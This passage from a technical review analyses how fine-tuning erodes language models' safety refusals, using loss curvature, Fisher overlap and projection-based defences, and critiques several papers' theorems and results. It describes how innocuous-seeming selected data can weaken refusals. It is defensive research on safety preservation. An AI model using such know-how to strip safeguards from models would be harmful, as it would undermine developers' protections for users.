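The overlap of a weight change is $\delta^{\top}F\delta$, or $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ if we use the Hessian. It grows with the length of the change, so comparing directions requires a normalised version. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, divide it by the average for random changes of the same length:

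$$\alpha = \frac{n\,\delta^{\top}H\delta}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)\,\|\delta\|^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of weights. An $\alpha$ of 1 means that the change does as much damage as a random one. In the earlier toy loss with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, $\alpha$ is 2.97 along the sharpest direction and 0.0003 along the flattest. It can't exceed 3 with three weights, but it can be enormous in a network with millions.

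Peng and colleagues measured $\alpha$ in image classifiers that learned ten categories of photographs and then ten others. At the first step of the new task, nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature for the old task. A random update would have about 0.06% of its squared length there. Over the first 80 steps, $\alpha$ was on the order of 1,000.

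They also compared three estimates of forgetting with the actual rise in the old task's loss. The quadratic estimate followed the rise well at first, while the estimate from the slope alone captured little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The slope mattered little because the networks had been trained close to a minimum of the old loss. The refusal margin on harmless prompts is not close to a minimum in this way.

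The alignment also appeared when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks can't fully explain it.

### Why the two sets of directions coincide

Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the weights learned on the old task. In a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, the gradient for the first layer is $W_2^{\top}e\,x^{\top}$, where $e$ is the new task's error at the output. A change $\Delta W_1$ alters the old task's output by $W_2\,\Delta W_1\,x$.

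Suppose the hidden layer has 100 units, but after training on the old task, $W_2$ responds to only ten directions in that 100-dimensional space. A change to $W_1$ that affects only the other 90 directions doesn't change the output, so it can neither harm the old task nor help the new one. The new task's gradient therefore has no component in those 90 directions, and its updates are confined to the ten that the old task depends on.

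Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, in which the new task is a randomly rotated copy of the old one. At the first step, the alignment is at least roughly

$$\alpha \gtrsim \frac{n}{2d\;\mathrm{erank}\big(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(A) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A)^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(A^2)},$$

where $d$ is the input dimension, $L$ is the number of layers and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values of the old task's input-output correlation. The effective rank counts the large eigenvalues and largely ignores the small ones.

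A network with one layer has $n = d^2$ and an exponent of zero, so the bound is 1/2 and doesn't guarantee any alignment. With two layers, 784 input pixels and ten equal singular values, the bound is about 78. In experiments on handwritten digits, the alignment didn't depend on the rank with one layer but fell in proportion to the rank with two or more, as predicted.

Peng and colleagues explain that most random directions have almost no effect on any task, while gradients follow directions to which the network responds. This explanation suggests something milder than their description of the new task as an implicit adversarial attack on the old one. A large $\alpha$ therefore shows that the average over random directions badly underestimates forgetting. We could use $\alpha$ to predict which of two fine-tuning runs will do more damage only if it differed between them.

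Peng and colleagues' attempt to lower $\alpha$ is more relevant to prediction. Existing gradient projection methods remove the part of each layer's update that acts on the old task's inputs, which cut $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100. They added a second projection that removes the part that writes to outputs to which the old task is sensitive. On the ten-part version of the photograph benchmark, adding this projection to a method called GPM reduced average forgetting from 9.0 to 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy measured immediately after learning each task fell only from 89.2% to 87.2%, so weaker learning explains little of the improvement.

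In related runs, the second projection lowered $\alpha$ further, while update length and the trace of the Hessian stayed the same or rose. This is good evidence that the direction of the updates matters separately from their length and from overall curvature, at least in image classifiers trained from scratch. The proof covers only linear networks at the first step, and Peng and colleagues leave open how the alignment arises in nonlinear networks.

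### Estimating overlap in a language model

Nobody can store the full Fisher matrix of a language model. For 1.7 billion weights it would have about $3 \times 10^{18}$ entries. But if researchers estimate it from $N$ gradients $g_1, \dots, g_N$, the overlap reduces to

$$\delta^{\top}F\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i^{\top}\delta)^2.$$

Each inner product estimates, to first order, how much the weight change alters the log-probability of one sample reply. Overlap is the average of the squares of these inner products, so it is closely related to the gradient couplings that explain over-refusal, but squaring removes the sign. Overlap is the same whether a weight change raises the log-probability of every sample reply by 0.1 nats or lowers it by that amount. If the replies are helpful answers to harmless questions, overlap therefore doesn't distinguish an improvement (the increase) from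 damage (the decrease).

The gradients are still very long vectors, so Springer and colleagues treat each weight matrix as a separate block. This ignores interactions between matrices. If the change in one matrix raises a refusal's log-probability by 0.3 and the change in another lowers it by 0.3, the two effects cancel, but each block still adds 0.09 to the score.

Within each block, Springer and colleagues multiply the flattened gradients and weight changes by the same random matrix of +1s and −1s, which compresses each to 4,096 numbers. Random projection approximately preserves inner products. If the projection is scaled to preserve lengths, the inner product of two vectors of length 1 is typically off by about 1/64.

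That error may be large compared with the signal. On average, the projection adds $\|g\|^2\|\delta\|^2/4096$ to each squared inner product. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, this is 1,024 times the value expected for a random weight change without projection. An $\alpha$ of 1,000, like those in Peng and colleagues' image classifiers, would produce a signal about as large as this error. When the true overlap is much smaller than that, the score mostly reflects the length of the weight change multiplied by the size of the gradients.

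The choice of sample replies also matters, because the Fisher matrix in the KL formula averages over the model's own replies, while Springer and colleagues used BeaverTails completions. The two estimates can diverge if the model would have worded its refusals differently.

### Ranking fine-tuned models by overlap

Springer and colleagues used this score to test whether overlap separates dangerous from harmless fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both by training all the weights and by using LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

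| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
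| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama ended at 1.10, slightly below the starting score.

When all the weights were trained, the bad financial and medical advice produced about as much overlap as the openly harmful examples. The summaries, random Alpaca examples and school mathematics produced substantially less. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception, because their overlap wasn't clearly higher than that of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the diversity of Alpaca may be responsible.

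This exception matters because overlap failed to identify the one dataset in the experiment whose danger a careful reader would probably have missed too. Anyone who read the financial and medical datasets could see that the advice was bad. The selected Alpaca examples look harmless, but they raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, about as much as the bad medical advice did. Earlier researchers had used gradient matching to select them because they weaken refusals.

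The school mathematics result on Qwen is also a problem for using overlap to predict damage. The dataset had low overlap, like the other harmless datasets, but its harmfulness score of 3.42 was much closer to the 3.86 for bad medical advice than to the 2.15 for dialogue summaries. Here overlap seems to match the researchers' categories better than it matches the measured damage. Springer and colleagues plot the overlap for each block of the network, but they don't report its correlation with harmfulness or compare it with the length of the weight change alone.

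With LoRA, overlap showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Llama's scores ranged from 1.10 to 4.89, so a lack of variation can't be the reason. Springer and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. LoRA may add new leading directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. Alternatively, LoRA's restricted updates may depend more on the second-order effects in their theory of how training bends towards sensitive directions.

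This experiment concerned safety erosion in finished models. Researchers could apply the same calculation to over-refusal if they replaced the safe completions with helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and kept the sign of each inner product.

### Moving the calculation before training

Instead of waiting for the finished weight change, a developer can use the update that each training example would cause. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these updates to score each example's risk of eroding safety. They fine-tune the model on harmful data and record the weight change as a danger direction, then apply preference training on safety data to obtain a safety direction. An example's risk score is the cosine between its one-step update and the danger direction, minus the cosine between that update and the safety direction,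 summed over the weight matrices.

The score keeps the sign and doesn't use curvature. It requires two training runs to set up, but the developer can then score a whole dataset before training on it. Wang and colleagues report that the score measured the risk of individual examples effectively across three models and two datasets, and that scores computed with one model transferred to other models.

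They also tracked these directions while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and barely moved along the safety direction. Supervised fine-tuning produced both the danger direction and this drift, so the two may share features unrelated to harm. A direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmless data would be a useful control.

While the projection onto the danger direction rose from 0 to 6, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A fixed quadratic formula predicts that damage accelerates as the weights move further, but it doesn't easily explain such a large drop during slow movement. The measured direction may miss some of the relevant movement, or the curvature may have changed.

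*When Safety Routing Breaks* found that after training on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix had risen 11.2-fold for one weight matrix in the last layer, compared with about 1.2-fold for a Fisher matrix computed on science questions. The paper treats this increase in curvature as part of the reason refusals fail. It could also be a consequence, because the researchers computed the safety matrix from gradients on refusals, which grow when refusals become less likely. Either way, a Fisher matrix from the starting model was out of date after very little training.

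That study also casts doubt on ranking examples by their gradients. Fine-tuning broke refusals about equally whether the examples were random, had gradients that conflicted most with safety, or had gradients that conflicted least. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, however, the selected Alpaca examples damaged Llama far more than random ones did when all the weights were trained. The choice of harmless examples may therefore matter more for some models and training settings than for others.

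### Why flat directions are not unused

Low overlap is reassuring only if flat directions are unimportant. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by removing the flatter parts of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. This was a form of unlearning, meant to stop the model from reciting passages of its training text.

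They estimated curvature with K-FAC, an approximation that needs only two modest matrices for each weight matrix:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \quad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],$$

where $a$ is the input to the weight matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. Each eigenvalue of the approximation is the product of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $G$. After collecting these matrices from about 20 million tokens of text, Merullo and colleagues rewrote the weights in terms of the eigenvectors. They kept the sharpest components that together held 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero, in two weight matrices in each of three late layers.

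| Ability | Share of original performance kept | Example score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4 to 81.2 |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0 to 72.0 |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article: 78.0 to 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | School mathematics: 67.5 to 44.7 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Web text: 99.9 to 3.4 |

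The damage to mathematics was mostly in the arithmetic. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rarer relations. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but changed by only a few points for common relations such as a country's largest city.

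Merullo and colleagues attribute these losses to the Fisher matrix being an average over text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one prompt in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every prompt. The average curvatures are 0.1 and 1, so the first direction looks flatter. But a step of 0.1 along it adds 5 nats to the loss on the rare prompt, while the same step along the other direction adds 0.005 nats on every prompt. Averaging dilutes the curvature of such idiosyncratic directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, which is less accurate because a Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

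The experiment doesn't refute the quadratic formula, because deleting whole components is a large change. Deleting a component with little curvature can do considerable damage if the model has a lot of weight on it. The average loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.18 nats per token, but you couldn't tell from that figure that arithmetic performance would fall so much more than logic performance.

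A calculation on each task's own data was more informative. Before the edit, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly the hidden states for several tasks activated the sharpest and flattest components. Arithmetic and recall from memory relied more on the flat components than ordinary text did, while Boolean logic and answering questions from a supplied fact relied on them less. These differences matched the later pattern of damage, so the measurement forecast which abilities unlearning would harm, though only for a few tasks. It worked because the researchers looked at each ability separately.

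They also compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to switch off. The model still recited 60% of a separate set of historical quotations after BalancedSubnet, compared with 16% after the curvature edit. However, BalancedSubnet preserved school mathematics better, with a score of 61.0. Because the two methods removed different amounts of recitation, the comparison doesn't show which would be more selective if they removed the same amount.

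### Using curvature to restore refusals

Curvature can also help design a weight change that does less damage. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) use it to repair safety lost during fine-tuning. They first compared six models before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Each model's losses on individual harmful prompts before fine-tuning correlated with its losses afterwards at 0.77 to 0.995. On ordinary Alpaca instructions, the correlations were only −0.06 to 0.51.

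For Llama 3 8B, they also mapped how the loss changed on a 20-by-20 grid of small weight changes. The curvature pattern differed by 1.46% for harmful prompts and 20.37% for ordinary ones. With LoRA, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms structurally intact but shifts them to less influential regions of the weights.

At most, the results show that fine-tuning left the model's relative losses on harmful text much as they were. The loss measures how well the model predicts a piece of text, not whether it would refuse the request. A correlation also stays at 1 if every loss falls by the same amount, and the average loss on harmful prompts did fall, from 8.54 to 8.09. The grid covers only two directions out of billions.

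Their repair method doesn't depend on this interpretation. It looks for the weight change that most increases the loss on harmful prompts for a given amount of predicted damage to the retain set. The solution is proportional to

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}},$$

which shortens the step in directions that are sharp for the retain set. If the retain Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and the gradient is $(1, 1)$, the step is $(0.01, 1)$. It raises the forget loss by 1.01 to first order and the retain loss by 0.505. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the forget loss would raise the retain loss by about 12.9.

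Bach and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian only for the LoRA weights, using ten pairs of weight and gradient changes. Some of those pairs come from harmful prompts, so the matrix reflects more than the behaviour to preserve. Three rounds of the update were enough, and each took about seven minutes on a single GPU.

| Model | Harmful responses: original, fine-tuned, restored | School mathematics: original, fine-tuned, restored |
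|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4%, 25.5%, 3.0% | 75.2, 72.4, 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0%, 24.7%, 1.5% | 76.4, 60.2, 75.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0%, 21.4%, 0.0% | 20.1, 19.6, 22.1 |

Other abilities mostly remained steady or improved. Llama-3.1's TruthfulQA score, for example, rose from 39.0 after fine-tuning to 43.6, close to the original model's 45.5. The models did worse on the task they had been fine-tuned for, where the average loss rose by 0.1 to 0.2.

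A partial return to the original model could also explain these figures. Each update includes a penalty that shrinks the LoRA weights towards zero, and weights of zero would restore the original model, including its refusals and mathematical ability. During the repair of Qwen, the correlation between its losses on Dolly and those of the original model rose from 0.01 to about 0.46. Shrinking the LoRA weights without the curvature step would show how much of the improvement comes from this penalty. Bach and colleagues compare their method with a first-order method only by plotting the paths both take through the weights, so the contribution of curvature remains unclear.

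They don't report how often the restored models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The retain set came from Dolly's ordinary instructions, so it would protect those requests only to the extent that the instructions and the requests share high-curvature directions.

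## How curvature can turn training towards sensitive directions

A weight change can start with no overlap with the sharp directions and gain some later, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Springer and colleagues use this to explain how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. They argue that this damage initially grows with the fourth power of training time.

### A two-parameter example

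Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero. Fine-tuning minimises $x + xy$, and the loss on the behaviour to preserve is $50y^2$. This second loss has curvature 100 along $y$ and is flat along $x$. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is $(1+y,\ x)$, which equals $(1, 0)$ at the start, so the first step changes only $x$ and does no damage.

After that step $x$ is negative, and the model can now lower $x + xy$ by raising $y$. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, short training gives

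$$x \approx -t, \qquad y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}t^2, \qquad 50y^2 \approx 12.5\,t^4,$$

where the training time $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The damage is 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.2$, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. If the first step had already moved $y$, the damage would have grown roughly as $t^2$, and doubling the time would only have quadrupled it.

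Products like $xy$ are common in neural networks because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights. A weight that has no influence on the new task can therefore start to influence it once a weight in another layer changes.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues generalise this with three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix of the preserved behaviour at the starting weights, and let $P$ be the projection onto its $d$ sharpest eigenvectors. Let $g$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

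- Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- Initial orthogonality: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$, so training starts out almost perpendicular to the sharp directions.
- Curvature coupling: $\|F^{1/2} P H_{\text{ft}}\, g\| \ge \gamma$, so the gradient turns towards the sharp directions at a minimum rate.

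In the example $H_{\text{ft}}\,g = (0, 1)$. Multiplying by $F^{1/2}$ scales the second entry by $\sqrt{100}$, so $\gamma = 10$.

Their first theorem states that a weight change $\delta$ does damage of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\|F^{1/2}P\delta\|^2$, minus a cubic remainder. The second bounds the drift into the sharp directions under gradient flow:

$$\|F^{1/2}P\,\delta(t)\| \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

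Substituting the leading term of the second result into the first gives $\gamma^2t^4/8$, which for $\gamma = 10$ is the $12.5\,t^4$ of the example.

Springer and colleagues state the result as growth of order $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, which counts the curvature twice because their formal definition of $\gamma$ already includes $F^{1/2}$. The extra $\lambda$ would make the damage in the example $1{,}250\,t^4$, which is 100 times too high. The proof in their appendix ends with $\gamma^2t^4$ and no $\lambda$. Including $\lambda$ is correct only if $\gamma$ measures the turning without $F^{1/2}$, as they seem to intend in their informal summary. In that case $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 100 and the damage is again $12.5\,t^4$.

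The cubic remainder is a more serious problem. The weights move a distance of about $t$, so the remainder can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ at short times. If the remainder were exactly $t^3$, the lower bound in the example would be $12.5\,t^4 - t^3$, which is negative until $t = 0.08$. So the fourth-power law doesn't follow from the two theorems alone. It holds in the example because the preserved loss is exactly quadratic.

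### Rotation of the sensitive directions

The quadratic approximation leaves out terms that can change the result completely, because the sensitive directions may rotate as the weights move. The three preserved losses below have the same Hessian at the start, so with the same fine-tuning loss they satisfy the three conditions with identical constants. The last column shows what happens if a defence holds $y$ at zero throughout training.

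| Preserved loss | Damage at $t = 0.1$ | Damage with $y$ held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| $50y^2$ | 0.00125 | 0 |
| $50(y - x^2/2)^2$ | 0.000000008 | 0.00125 |
| $50(y + x^2/2)^2$ | 0.005 | 0.00125 |

With the second loss, the weights that cause no damage lie along the curve $y = x^2/2$, and training happens to follow almost the same curve. With the third loss, the no-damage curve bends the other way, and the damage is four times as large as with the first loss.

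Springer and colleagues treat rotation in an appendix and describe its effects as constant-factor and lower-order corrections. However, the bound they derive there subtracts $\rho t^2$ from the drift of $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, where $\rho$ reflects how fast the sensitive subspace can rotate. Both terms grow as $t^2$, so fast rotation can cancel the guarantee even when training is very short. They require $\gamma > \rho$, but the bound is positive only if $\gamma > 2\rho$. The fourth power may still be typical of training that starts perpendicular to the sharp directions, but a forecast based on $\gamma$ alone could be far too high or too low.

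It is unclear how much real subspaces rotate. *Taming Curvature* (2026) computed the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer during training and found that the top eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, between successive measurements. If they all went the same way, though, 16 turns of 0.1 radians would add up to about a right angle.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that a subspace can look stable merely because the weights have barely moved. They therefore divide the rotation by the distance travelled:

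$$\text{instability} = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2}}{\|\theta - \theta'\|},$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are the top $K$ eigenvectors at weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$. In two small image classifiers with ten classes, the top nine directions settled down by this measure, but the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 did not. In a third network, successive subspaces overlapped almost perfectly, yet rotation per unit of distance stayed high. These networks were learning a single task from scratch, and it is hard to say how many directions would play the role of those nine in a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

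Estimation error can also make a subspace appear to rotate. Some memory-saving training methods repeatedly estimate the main directions of the gradient, and *No Subspace to Track* (2026) measured how much those estimates change. In Pythia-1B, a small open language model, each new set of directions was almost perpendicular to the last. In a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, the average angle was about 63 degrees, which the paper attributes to about 39 directions that recur between estimates. A defence that estimates its protected subspace once from a small sample may therefore protect many directions that another sample would not reproduce.

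### Whether fine-tuning meets the conditions

The theory excludes the case in which the fine-tuning gradient already overlaps with the sharp directions. Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime, and over-refusal probably belongs to it, because harmful prompts and the harmless prompts that resemble them have coupled gradients from the start. Even a small initial overlap can outweigh the turning. In the example, a first gradient that pushed $y$ upwards at a rate of 0.05 would move $y$ further than the turning would until $t = 0.1$. Peng and colleagues found such an overlap in image classifiers from the first update, so the first-order regime may be common even for unrelated tasks.

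The theory also assumes that the model starts out optimal for the preserved behaviour, so it seems better suited to abilities that are already strong and have little in common with the safety data.

Another assumption is gradient flow, but developers usually fine-tune with Adam or a variant of it. In the example, ten steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 cause damage of about 0.001. Ten steps of Adam with its usual settings cause about 0.3, because Adam magnifies the small gradient along $y$ until $y$ moves nearly as fast as $x$. The damage then grows roughly as $t^2$. The example may exaggerate this effect, since its sensitive direction is a single weight and Adam rescales the update to each weight separately.

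The theorems also apply only up to an unspecified time. The forgetting that Su and Zhang studied required weight changes far larger than the ones they had used to validate their local model.

Springer and colleagues cite the speed of safety failures as support for the fourth-power law, including reports that refusals can drop sharply within five training steps. But damage that follows a fourth-power law grows slowly at first. If two kinds of damage both reach 1 at $t = 1$, the one that grows as $t^2$ is at 0.01 by $t = 0.1$, while the one that grows as $t^4$ is at only 0.0001. A collapse within five steps looks more like the result of direct overlap. It could also happen because refusal works like a switch, so any smooth drift can cause a sudden failure.

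Their experiments test whether sensitivity is low-rank and how much the final weight changes overlap, but they don't test $\gamma$ or how damage grows over time. The eigenvalues they plot fall off steeply, although some of the low rank may come from the small sample of 100 completions.

They suggest that developers estimate $\gamma$ before training, but elsewhere they say that the second-order calculation this needs is computationally prohibitive. Computing the full Hessian is prohibitive, but $\gamma$ requires only the product $H_{\text{ft}}\,g$. A developer could approximate this product by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, recomputing the gradient on the same data and dividing the difference by the size of the move. The fourth-power law would be even easier to check. On a log-log plot, early KL divergence on refusals should rise with a slope of 4 if the law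 holds, compared with 2 for direct overlap.

### Defences that fix a protected subspace once

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions protects only temporarily unless the projection tracks the sensitive subspace as it changes. This is right for a defence that checks only the first gradient. A defence that projects every update keeps the weights from moving into the protected subspace, however strongly the fine-tuning gradient turns towards it, but it can still fail if the subspace itself rotates. In the second row of the table, holding $y$ at zero causes damage that unrestricted training would have avoided.

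One of the defences they criticise is GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*. It computes a projector once from several hundred harmful prompts and applies it throughout LoRA training. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples mixed in, a moderation model flagged 3.6% of its answers to malicious prompts with the projector and 52% without it. In a separate test, attack success stayed near its minimum through eight passes over the data with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it.

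The projector's effect seems to last because it forces the LoRA addition in each layer to output zero for the hidden states that the harmful prompts produce, which doesn't rely on a local approximation. Each layer then receives the same input on those prompts as before, so the model's answers to them stay the same no matter how far the weights move. This guarantee is exact only for prompts whose hidden states the projector covers. Zhang and colleagues still measured a harmful score of 24.8% with 120 prompts, but it fell to between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

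*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to limit off-target damage. The method computes the projector from general tasks before safety training starts, and the paper reports almost no loss on seven general benchmarks. The method would be harder to use against over-refusal, because preventing any change on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones could also prevent the model from learning to refuse the harmful ones.

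The case for updating the protected subspace is stronger when a method protects gradients instead of hidden states. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes from each safety update the part that lies along two reference gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. In the example, the gradient of $50y^2$ is zero at the start, so this method would initially remove nothing. Once $y$ had drifted, a recomputed gradient would point along $y$, and using it could block further movement.

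They varied how often they recomputed the reference gradients while training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Reference gradients | Safety (StrongReject) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) | MMLU | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 63.60 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| Computed once | 65.07 | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 |
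| Every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a fixed projection can become stale. The factual recall scores fit this well, since computing the gradients once gave no protection, while updating them every five steps kept the score at its original level of about 3.3. But the MMLU score was highest with the fixed projection, and instruction following showed no steady trend. Each update also draws a new batch of reference examples, so some of the benefit could come from sampling more data. Repeatedly recomputing the gradients at the original weights, with new examples each time, would distinguish between the two explanations.

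### Curvature and the reversal of fine-tuning

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (ICML 2026) measured how much curvature contributed to forgetting during training. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M on fine-tuning and pretraining data mixed in different proportions, then trained it further on pretraining data alone. At each step of this second phase, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a first-order part, due to its slope, and a second-order part, due to its curvature.

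The second-order part contributed more to the forgetting when the share of fine-tuning data was larger. The fine-tuning loss had also become sharper along the direction of the later updates. The study concludes that further training can erase a fine-tuned behaviour even when the two gradients don't conflict. For safety training, this would mean that refusals learned from a concentrated dataset are easier to undo, which is safety erosion rather than off-target damage.

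The result supports a role for curvature in forgetting, but the study didn't test the turning mechanism. It measured the curvature of the loss that later training raises, whereas $\gamma$ also depends on the curvature of the loss that training minimises. The split between first-order and second-order damage also depends on the step size. With a loss of $50y^2$, a single step from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, all of it second-order. If ten equal steps cover the same distance, the total is still 0.5, but the first-order parts add up to 0.45. With infinitely small steps, as in Springer and colleagues' theorems, the second-order part would vanish even though curvature had caused all of the damage.

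## Preconditioned updates in unlearning

Bach and colleagues repaired lost refusals with a step that was shorter in directions where the retain set's loss has high curvature. Several unlearning methods take the same kind of step to limit off-target damage. The approach suits unlearning because the developer already has a retain set from which to compute the curvature.

### The least-damage update

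Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget objective, which unlearning tries to increase, and let $F$ be the Fisher matrix of the retain set. To first order, a weight change $\delta$ increases the forget objective by $g^{\top}\delta$. If the developer wants a gain of $c$, the least damaging way to get it is the solution of

$$\min_{\delta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^{\top}\delta = c.$$

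At the solution, the gradient of the damage, $F\delta$, must be a multiple of $g$, because otherwise a small sideways movement would reduce the damage without changing the gain. Solving for $\delta$ and scaling it to give a gain of $c$ produces

$$\delta^* = \frac{c\,F^{-1}g}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}, \qquad \text{damage} = \frac{c^2}{2\,g^{\top}F^{-1}g}.$$

The preconditioner here is $F^{-1}$, which divides the component of the gradient along each eigenvector of $F$ by the corresponding eigenvalue. A plain gradient step with the same gain is $c\,g/\|g\|^2$, and its damage is $c^2\,g^{\top}Fg/(2\|g\|^4)$.

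In the earlier example, $F$ is $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. The plain step that achieves a gain of 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and it causes damage of 12.6. The preconditioned step with the same gain is about $(0.01, 0.99)$, and it causes damage of 0.495.

Optimization researchers call this direction the natural gradient, and McKinney and colleagues call a step along it a Gauss-Newton step. *AIM* (2026) derives the same direction for the image encoder of a vision-language model. It computes the retain set's Fisher matrix by subtracting the forget set's matrix from the full data's, so the unlearning step needs no retained images.

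The damage formula gives a forecast, because a developer can compute it from the starting model and the two datasets before changing any weights. It predicts that unlearning one forget set will do more damage than unlearning another if $g^{\top}F^{-1}g$ is smaller for the first. The experiments below use the formula to choose updates, not to forecast which forget sets will do the most damage when unlearned.

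### How much preconditioning can save

Let $w_i$ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the $i$-th eigenvector of $F$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Dividing the plain step's damage by the preconditioned step's damage gives

$$r = \Big(\sum_i w_i\lambda_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\lambda_i}\Big), \qquad 1 \le r \le \frac{(\kappa+1)^2}{4\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $F$. The upper limit is the Kantorovich inequality, and it has a short proof. If all eigenvalues lie between $m$ and $M$, then $(M-\lambda_i)(\lambda_i-m)$ is never negative, which rearranges to $\lambda_i + mM/\lambda_i \le m+M$. Averaging over the eigenvectors with weights $w_i$ shows that the first sum plus $mM$ times the second is at most $m+M$. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so $mM\,r \le (m+M)^2/4$. Dividing by $mM$ gives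 the limit.

For a condition number of 100, the limit is 25.5, and the example above reaches it because its gradient is split evenly between the sharpest and flattest directions. Preconditioning helps less with other gradients, and with some it doesn't help.

| Forget gradient | Damage from plain step | Damage from preconditioned step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 12.6 | 0.495 | 25.5 |
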